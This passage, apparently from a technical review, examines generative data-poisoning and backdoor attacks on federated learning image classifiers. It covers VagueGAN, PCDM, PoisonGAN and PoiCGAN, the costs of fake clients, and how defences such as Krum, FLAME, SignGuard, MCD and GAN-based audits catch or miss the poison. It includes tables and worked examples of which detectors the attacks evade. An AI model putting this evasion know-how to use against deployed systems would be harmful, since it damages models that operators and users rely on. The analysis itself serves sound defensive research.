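The exception is CIFAR-100, where VagueGAN and PCDM lowered accuracy by 16.3 and 18.4 points, about twice as much as label flipping or heavy noise. Part of that drop may be due to the victim model. When Sun and colleagues used PCDM at the same 30% share against a stronger network, ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 10.7 points, from 65.99% to 55.26%. Losing the malicious clients' real images may also contribute, but the table has no row for clients that send nothing, which would help measure that effect.

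#### PoisonGAN and label flipping

PoisonGAN and label flipping were almost equally harmful. Across all four datasets, both data distributions and every malicious share, their results never differed by more than 1.4 points. In 30 of the 32 comparisons, the difference was 0.4 points or less.

The test was unfavourable to PoisonGAN, so this result supports the objection that PoisonGAN is only data augmentation less strongly than it appears to. Sun and colleagues describe their version as an off-the-shelf GAN that enlarges the client's dataset before label flipping. They don't mention using the global model as the discriminator, which is how the original imitates classes the client doesn't hold. That ability would help little in the IID tests anyway, because every client has images of nearly every class. Finally, PoisonGAN causes specific errors chosen by the attacker, and overall accuracy is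 a poor measure of these.

#### VagueGAN and PCDM

Sun and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 contradict their claim that PCDM is consistently more effective than the other attacks, particularly on complex tasks such as this one.

| Data | Attack | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | VagueGAN | 51.5 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 39.4 |
| IID | PCDM | 52.1 | 47.6 | 44.7 | 37.3 |
| Non-IID | VagueGAN | 51.0 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 35.1 |
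| Non-IID | PCDM | 49.7 | 47.0 | 41.3 | 37.2 |

VagueGAN did more damage than PCDM in four of the eight cases. The model's accuracy across all eight averaged 44.7% under VagueGAN and 44.6% under PCDM. With IID data, the more damaging attack switched each time the malicious share rose, which suggests that chance differences between runs can amount to a percentage point or two.

On the other three datasets, PCDM was ahead in 21 of 24 cases, but never by more than 1.5 points. The published table has no error margins or repeated runs. For a model that is about 72% accurate, testing on 10,000 images alone gives a standard error of about 0.45 points. That is more than twice the 0.2-point gap between the two attacks on IID CIFAR-10 at 30%. Scoring both attacks on the same images reduces that error somewhat, but randomness in training adds to it. Still, PCDM's many small leads suggest that it has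 a slight advantage on these datasets.

Sun and colleagues reimplemented all the rival attacks themselves, so each attack's result depends on how well they tuned it. This is less of a concern for VagueGAN, because four of them helped design it.

### How many clients an attacker can control

All these figures depend on the share of clients the attacker controls. In the main experiments, the attacker controlled 5% to 30% of clients for VagueGAN and PCDM, 20% for the data-free attacks by Huang and colleagues, and 40% for PoiCGAN. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such shares are unrealistic for federations of phones. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million devices to control 25% of them.

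Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically compromise at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit is lower for model poisoning because the attacker has to break into each device and alter the software. Buying a phone for this purpose costs about $25, and the attacker must then gain full control of it, evade malware scanners and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. They add that anyone with this much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

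These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from a count of compromised devices. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such a system, so they have knowledge that outsiders lack but may also have a reason to see the system as safe.

The lower limit may also apply to some generative attacks that seem to involve only data. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a phone uses a different model from the one it is helping to train, so an attacker has to break into the device to read the model being trained. PoisonGAN and the attacks by Huang and colleagues need that model, the current global model, to guide their generators. VagueGAN and PCDM need only the client's own data, so the 0.1% limit would apply to them.

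#### Damage at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested label flipping, a form of data poisoning, and direct model poisoning on federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 drawn per round. Under plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy more, to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on Purchase.

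The paper is inconsistent about its third dataset, FEMNIST, which contains handwritten letters and digits. The introduction gives losses of 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning, while the results section gives about 5 and 2. CIFAR-10 had 1,000 clients by default, and 0.01% of them would be a tenth of a client, so the researchers must have approximated that share.

Their conclusion that plain averaging is "highly robust" also depends on measuring the highest accuracy in a run. Their model-poisoning attacker multiplies its update by an enormous number, and they write that the global model learns nothing further once the server selects a single attacker. With 3 attackers among 34,000 clients and 50 clients drawn per round, the server has about an 89% chance of selecting at least one attacker within 500 rounds. In most runs, then, the reported accuracy must be the level reached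 before the attack ruined the model. An operator could go back to an earlier version but could not simply continue training. The result is much more convincing for servers that limit the length of each update, where accuracy fell by at most about one point at realistic shares of attackers.

To find the worst case on CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and colleagues gave each malicious client 50,000 poisoned samples, a thousand times as many as an average honest client held. Data poisoning still did negligible damage on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST when up to 1% of clients were malicious. A generator can supply unlimited samples, but more samples alone evidently don't make up for having few malicious clients.

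More harmful samples might do measurable damage when only 0.1% of clients are malicious, but Shejwalkar and colleagues tested no generative attack. With 5% malicious clients and IID data, PCDM lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 points, compared with 0.6 for label flipping. If damage shrinks in proportion to the malicious share, a crude estimate is that PCDM at 0.1% would lower accuracy by about 0.04 points, which is too little to measure.

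This reassurance applies only to untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a federation with modern defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% backdoor accuracy with 8 malicious participants out of about 80,000 (0.01%). The generated backdoors come closer than the untargeted attacks to working with a realistic share of malicious clients. IBA needed one client in 200, and Bad-PFL still worked with one in 100.

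#### Cheap fake clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps fake accounts out. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) examines what happens if the operator doesn't, and prices a fake client at $1. The federation in its experiments has 3,400 honest clients, and the server limits the length of updates.

| Malicious share | Fake clients | Cost | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 179 | $179 | 1.4 points |
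| 10% | 378 | $378 | 3.7 points |
| 20% | 850 | $850 | 7.5 points |
| 30% | 1,458 | $1,458 | 17.0 points |

Adding a few compromised clients helped at some shares. At a 20% share, an attack with 11 compromised and 837 fake clients cost $1,100 and lowered accuracy by 9.8 points.

At these prices, an attacker could afford the share of clients that most poisoning papers assume, at least in a small federation with open registration, but the cost grows with the number of honest clients. In a federation of a billion phones, a 30% share would take about 429 million fake clients and cost $429 million. Even a 0.1% share would take about a million fake clients and cost about $1 million, and the operator would have to miss the new accounts.

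Federations of companies have at most about 100 members, so one malicious member makes up at least about 1% of the federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely there because the members are bound by contract and maintain their software professionally. They found that data poisoning by a small share of the companies' users had no effect. PoiCGAN's attacker controls 40% of the companies themselves, and the paper doesn't explain how the attacker gains that control.

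### Evidence from deployed systems

The published experiments on generative poisoning used setups that differ greatly from working systems. Sun and colleagues simulated their wireless network, Liu and colleagues ran their whole federation on one server with two graphics cards, and PoisonGAN ran on a prototype. Sun and colleagues claim that PCDM threatens real wireless deployments because it also lowered accuracy on VRAI, a collection of vehicle photographs taken in practical conditions. However, the clients, server and attackers in that experiment were still simulated.

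The tasks used in tests also differ from those of deployed systems. Most generative attacks on federated learning have been tested on small images, whereas the three deployed systems named by Shejwalkar and colleagues predict the next word (Gboard), recognise speech (Apple's Siri) and predict credit risk (the Chinese bank WeBank). Success with blurred pictures of clothing or mislabelled images of steel scratches is weak evidence about an attack on typed text or credit records.

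The real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, against Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, did not involve federated learning. It is not known whether anyone has used generated data to poison a deployed federation, and a lack of reported cases would not settle the question. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator may have no reliable benchmark for its own task. If an attack holds a model at 80% when it could have reached 85%, the operator may believe 80% is the best the model can do.

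## How servers detect or limit generated poison

A federated server receives model updates, not training samples, so it can't run the loss check that Yang and colleagues proposed or the outlier filter that pGAN had to pass. It can instead compare the updates' distances and directions, follow one client over many rounds, or test each client's model on artificial data. Generated poison has been harder to catch with these methods than ordinary label flipping, although several of the published tests gave the attacker unusually good conditions.

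### Distance between updates

Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together. If $n$ clients send updates and the server expects at most $f$ attackers, client $i$ gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2,$$

where $u_i$ is its update and $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

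Suppose each update is a single number. Four honest clients send 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and one attacker sends −5.0. With $f = 1$, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the two nearest updates. The scores are 0.40, 0.20, 0.32, 0.80 and 74.44, so Krum chooses 1.2, which has the lowest score. Plain averaging would have given 0.16, while the average of the honest updates is 1.45.

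If the attacker sends 1.1 instead, that update scores 0.02, the lowest of the five, and Krum uses only that update. Plain averaging would only have moved the result from 1.45 to 1.38. Krum is good at removing crude attacks, but it can give more weight than averaging would to a malicious update that resembles the honest ones.

Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. In the first example, keeping three gives 1.27, and the server discards an honest client's update of 2.0 as well as the attacker's. Two simpler rules treat each weight separately. The median takes the middle value, which is 1.2 here. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.27.

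Multi-Krum must also be given the number of updates to discard. Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, simulated 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and drew 10 at random each round. Multi-Krum discarded one update per round and caught 67% to 68% of the malicious ones on MNIST, which is about the most it could have caught. About a third of random draws include no attacker and about a quarter include two or more, so discarding one update every round will miss some malicious ones. Under one of the four attacks, the missed updates reduced the model's accuracy to 11%.

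### Direction, and PCDM's results

SignGuard checks each update's direction as well as its length. It counts how many weights each update raises and lowers, groups clients with similar counts, and drops updates of abnormal length. If honest updates raise about 700 of 1,000 weights, an attacker who reverses an honest update raises only about 300, so the update stands out despite its normal length. LASA filters each layer separately, so it can reject one layer of a client's update and keep the others. It first reduces each update to its largest changes, then keeps the layers whose changes have a normal size and a normal mix of signs.

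The PCDM paper tests its attack against Multi-Krum, SignGuard and LASA with a ResNet-18 as the victim model. The table gives the global model's accuracy in percent for different shares of malicious clients.

| Dataset | Malicious share | FedAvg | Multi-Krum | SignGuard | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 90.25 | 83.51 | 89.90 | 91.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 88.79 | 83.40 | 87.69 | 89.54 |
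| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 87.61 | 83.11 | 87.30 | 88.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 84.73 | 82.79 | 85.32 | 85.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 65.99 | 52.66 | 63.64 | 63.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 63.59 | 52.38 | 61.73 | 63.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 60.73 | 51.69 | 60.89 | 62.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 55.26 | 50.68 | 56.83 | 61.15 |

They conclude that PCDM is a substantial threat to every rule they tested, but their figures are more mixed. Under Multi-Krum, the attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100. Multi-Krum itself lowered accuracy by much more, 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on CIFAR-100 without any attack, so a server with no defence did better even when 30% of its clients were malicious.

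LASA worked fairly well on CIFAR-100. It cut the damage at a 30% share from 10.7 points to 2.8, but lowered accuracy by 2.0 points when there was no attack. At a 10% share, it was slightly worse than no defence. On CIFAR-10, neither LASA nor SignGuard made much difference to the damage, which was 6.1 points under LASA, 4.6 under SignGuard and 5.5 under FedAvg. The results have no error margins, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

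### FLAME, and PoiCGAN's results

FLAME combines three measures, mainly against backdoors:

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates, groups those that point in similar directions, and keeps only a group that contains more than half of the clients.
2. It shortens every remaining update that is longer than the median length.
3. It averages the updates and adds random noise to the result.

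If five updates have lengths of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 6.0, the median is 1.2. If the grouping step doesn't remove the longest update, the server divides it by five to match the median, which removes most of what an attacker gains by scaling. The noise is meant to weaken any remaining backdoor, but too much would also weaken what the model has learned from honest clients.

With Robust Learning Rate (RLR), the server counts how many clients raise each weight and how many lower it. Suppose there are ten clients and the server requires a margin of at least four. If eight clients raise a weight and two lower it, the margin is six, so the server applies the average change. If six raise it and four lower it, the margin is only two, so the server moves the weight in the direction opposite to the average change.

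Liu and colleagues tested PoiCGAN and their three baseline attacks against FLAME, RLR and Krum. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Images and defence | Label flipping | Alternating model poisoning | Easiest-target attack | PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines, FLAME | 8.7 | 13.0 | 8.7 | 56.5 |
| Steel, RLR | 25.0 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| Textures, Krum | 15.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
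| Average | 16.2 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 67.2 |

PoiCGAN's average success rate fell from 83.97% without a defence to 67.17% with one, while most of the baselines failed. Small test sets can't explain a gap this large, but they do make the individual rates imprecise. For example, the 56.5% rate under FLAME matches 13 of 23 test images, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 77%.

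Each defence ran on a different dataset, so the results don't show which is best. FLAME's lower figure may be due to the power-line images. There is also no result for RLR without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy on steel from 94.4% to 77.3% was due to RLR itself.

The attacker's 40% share of clients is a bigger problem. Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, so with 10 clients per round it holds for at most three malicious clients. If the server draws 10 of the 20 clients at random and 8 are malicious, about two thirds of rounds contain four or more. FLAME relies on an honest majority, which is missing in about a third of rounds. PoiCGAN's success is therefore weak evidence of how these defences would perform under the conditions they were built for.

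Liu and colleagues ran each defence with the settings from its original paper and did not tune it to their attack, PoiCGAN. A server operator who knew about the attack might do better, for example by comparing clients on each class separately. The *BackDFL* tests of IBA are among the few independent results for generative attacks.

### Clients whose updates vary too little

VagueGAN's updates lie among the honest ones, so a check on distance tends to miss them. But a malicious client that trains on the same set of similar images in every round also sends similar models. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, use this uniformity to identify the client. Their Model Consistency-Based Defense (MCD) works in periods of 80 rounds:

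1. The server collects each client's models and uses PCA to reduce every model to a point in a plane.
2. For each client, it calculates the centre $c_i$ of these points and their average distance from the centre, $d_i$, called the footprint.
3. It averages the centres and footprints of a client it trusts and of other clients close to that one. This gives the baselines $c_{\text{base}}$ and $d_{\text{base}}$.
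4. It scores every client and removes those whose score exceeds a chosen multiple of the median score.

The score is

$$h_i = \lambda_1 \frac{\lVert c_i - c_{\text{base}} \rVert}{d_{\text{base}}} + \lambda_2\, \lvert d_{\text{base}} - d_i \rvert,$$

with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 2$ in the experiments. The first term catches clients whose models lie in an unusual place, as label flipping tends to cause. The second catches clients whose models vary by an unusual amount. In a published example with four VagueGAN clients among 20, the attackers had footprints between 0.92 and 1.35, and the honest clients had footprints between 3.29 and 8.33. The attackers' centres were unremarkable.

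Sun and colleagues compared MCD with outlier checks based on PCA and on UMAP, another method for reducing models to two dimensions. The table shows how many of the six malicious clients each method found, averaged over ten runs with 20 clients and IID Fashion-MNIST data.

| Attack | MCD | PCA | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| PoisonGAN | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Light noise | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
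| Heavy noise | 6.0 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| VagueGAN | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With four VagueGAN clients instead of six, MCD found an average of 3.9 of them and PCA found 0.6. Removing the six attackers raised accuracy from 84.77% to 87.89%, close to the 87.97% of a clean federation. PoisonGAN was as easy to detect as label flipping, which supports the view that its realistic images do little to hide the resulting updates.

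Sun and colleagues do not report false positive rates for these runs, and their list of settings omits the multiple that determines which clients are removed. If the four highest scores in each of their six published examples belong to the attackers, a multiple between about 2.25 and 2.5 would have separated attackers from honest clients in all six. A multiple of 2 would have removed an honest client in the VagueGAN example, and a multiple of 3 would have missed two attackers who used light noise.

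They also say that four other detectors failed against VagueGAN, but they did not faithfully reproduce at least one of these. They describe LoMar as based on kernel density estimation, then test a version that uses k-means clustering and flags clusters in which more than 80% of clients are poisoned, a percentage that a real server wouldn't know.

MCD can only track clients that take part repeatedly, because a single model has no footprint. When the server draws 5 of 20 clients per round, each client contributes about 20 models in 80 rounds. If it draws 100 of a million phones, a given phone has less than a 1% chance of taking part even once in that time. MCD also needs a client that is certain to be honest. The server can be this client if it has suitable training data.

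Uniformity is a weakness of VagueGAN, not of generated data in general. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who varies the generator would be much harder for MCD to detect. PCDM's updates are more varied, and its designers tested it on Fashion-MNIST against eight detectors, including MCD, PCA, UMAP and FedDMC. The detectors did well against label flipping, moderately well against noise and poorly against generated data. MCD was among the better ones against VagueGAN but failed to detect PCDM. Largely the same team built both the attack and the detector, so an independent group would need to repeat the test, preferably with a detector adapted to diffusion models.

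### Servers that generate their own test data

A server often lacks the test data it would need to check each client's model before averaging it. In PDGAN, published in 2020, the server trains a GAN to reconstruct data from the model updates, tests every client's model on the generated samples, and excludes clients whose accuracy falls below a threshold. *Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning using generative adversarial networks* describes a similar system. Both papers report success on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

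Zafar and colleagues write that earlier GAN-based audits depend on an outside dataset, and they remove this requirement by using the global model in place of the discriminator. PoisonGAN's attacker uses the same idea to imitate other clients' data. If $f_w$ is the global model and $\ell$ the classification loss, the server trains a conditional generator to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[\ell(f_w(G(z \mid y)),\, y)\big].$$

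The generator learns to make images that the global model assigns to the requested class. The images do not need to look realistic, because Zafar and colleagues want samples spread along the boundaries between classes, where a poisoned model's predictions are likely to differ from those of an unpoisoned one.

The server can then reject every client that scores below the round's average. Suppose eight honest clients score between 90% and 96%, and two attackers score 40% and 35%. The average is about 82%, so the server rejects only the attackers. But the rule also rejects below-average clients when every client is honest. In tests without an attack, it rejected 21% of honest updates on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10.

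With nearly IID data, these rejections did not reduce accuracy. In the published results, the audit caught every malicious update even when 30% of clients were malicious, and accuracy stayed at 99% on MNIST and 87% to 88% on CIFAR-10. A fixed threshold was much less reliable. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 97% of honest updates, and the model's accuracy was about 56%.

The results are much worse when clients hold very different data. On Fashion-MNIST, even without an attack, the audit reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, whereas FedAvg reached 85%. A client that holds mostly shirts probably scores badly on generated shoes, so the server may be rejecting clients for having unusual data. Zafar and colleagues nevertheless say their method preserves high accuracy in this setting. Their claim is closer to true for CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 71% without an attack and 62% to 67% under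 three of the four attacks when 30% of clients were malicious.

The four attacks were random updates, reversed updates, label flipping, and updates built to oppose the honest average, and none used generated data. PoiCGAN would be a harder test because it is meant to change only one kind of answer. In a task with ten classes, a client that misreads one class and gets the others right loses only 10 percentage points of accuracy on a balanced audit. The audit could also become less reliable as the attack succeeds. If the global model already classifies scratches as patches, some of the generated "patches" may look like scratches, and a poisoned client's predictions would match their labels.

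### What a certificate can promise

Some defences provably limit the effect of poisoned updates. In one type, the server divides the clients into fixed groups, trains a separate model with each group, and combines the models' predictions on each input by vote. A malicious client can affect only its own group's vote, however it produced its update.

Suppose 100 clients form 20 groups that each train one model, and 15 of the models classify an image as a 7 while 5 classify it as a 1. Each malicious client can switch at most one vote from 7 to 1, which reduces the lead of 10 by two. With four malicious clients, the vote would still be at least 11 to 9, so the answer is certain to stay 7, but a fifth could produce a tie.

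The proof covers VagueGAN, PCDM and PoiCGAN because it requires no assumptions about the poison, but it quickly becomes useless as the share of malicious clients grows. With 8 attackers among 20 clients, as in PoiCGAN, even with one client per group, the server could certify an answer only if at least 19 of the 20 models agreed on it. Each model also trains on only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy on difficult tasks.

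Certificates of this kind offer less protection against generated triggers such as those of IBA and Bad-PFL. They guarantee that malicious clients haven't changed the vote on a given image. If an image carries a trigger that fools honestly trained models too, the vote is wrong even without malicious clients, and the server certifies the wrong answer.

### When honest clients look unusual

Non-IID data cause trouble for every defence that treats unusual updates as suspicious. Zafar and colleagues cite a theoretical limit on aggregation rules. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of clients is malicious and $\rho$ measures how far apart honest updates can be, the expected squared error of the server's result is at least

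$$\varepsilon \rho^2.$$

With 10% malicious clients, the minimum error is 0.1 when $\rho = 1$ and 0.9 when $\rho = 3$, because attackers can imitate an honest minority with unusual data, and the server can't remove the attackers without risking removing the minority too. This limit applies to any rule that treats all clients alike. Zafar and colleagues claim that their audit avoids it because the audit filters clients before averaging, but the filter gives every client the same test, so it isn't clear why the limit wouldn't apply.

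In experiments on CIFAR-10, the median rule lost more accuracy under attack when clients' data varied more. When 10% of clients sent reversed updates, accuracy fell from 88% to 86% with nearly IID data, and from 70% to 58% when clients' data were very different.

In nearest-neighbour mixing, a published remedy, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including itself, before applying a rule such as Krum. In the example with updates of 1.0, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and −5.0, each honest update becomes 1.45 and the malicious one becomes −0.3. Krum then returns 1.45, the average of the honest updates, so the client that sent 2.0 still contributes. If the attacker sends 1.1 instead of −5.0, Krum returns 1.225 rather than the attacker's value.

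In Zafar and colleagues' tests on very different clients, the method lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point when there was no attack. When 10% of clients sent reversed updates, mixing with Krum reached 94% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 10% for Multi-Krum, but Multi-Krum did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with 55% against 50%. When 30% sent reversed updates, both failed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and reached only 22% to 25% on CIFAR-10.

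### When the server cannot see individual updates

Secure aggregation hides each client's update behind random numbers that cancel in the total. Suppose three clients want to send 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6. The first and second agree on the secret number 50, the second and third on 20, and the first and third on 30. In each pair, the client named first adds the number and the other subtracts it. The server receives 81.0, −28.8 and −48.4, from which it can learn only the sum of the updates, 3.8.

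Hiding individual client updates from the server protects clients from a server that might try to reconstruct their data. It also prevents Krum, FLAME, MCD and GAN-based audits from working in their ordinary form, because they all need to examine each client's update separately.

A partial solution is to run secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. With 20 clients in five groups of four, the server receives five averages. Two attackers in different groups make up 10% of the clients but affect 40% of the averages, and a third attacker could give them a majority. Discarding the two affected averages also discards the updates from six honest clients, which is likely to reduce accuracy when those clients hold rare data. Larger groups give clients more privacy, but the system then tolerates fewer attackers.

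Another approach keeps every update hidden by running the checks on encrypted or divided data. FLAME proposes a version in which two servers each hold part of every update and carry out the clustering and clipping together. In principle, this version is almost as accurate as ordinary FLAME. However, it requires much more computation and communication, and privacy depends on the two servers not sharing what they hold.

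A length limit is easier to combine with secure aggregation, since a client can prove cryptographically that its update is short enough without revealing it. Such limits worked well against untargeted attacks in tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues. But they mainly stop scaled updates, and neither PCDM nor the recommended form of PoiCGAN scales its updates.

MCD is especially hard to combine with secure aggregation because it has to track individual clients over time. A server could keep the groups fixed and measure each group's footprint instead, but in a group of four, the normal variation of three honest members would probably hide the uniformity of a malicious one.
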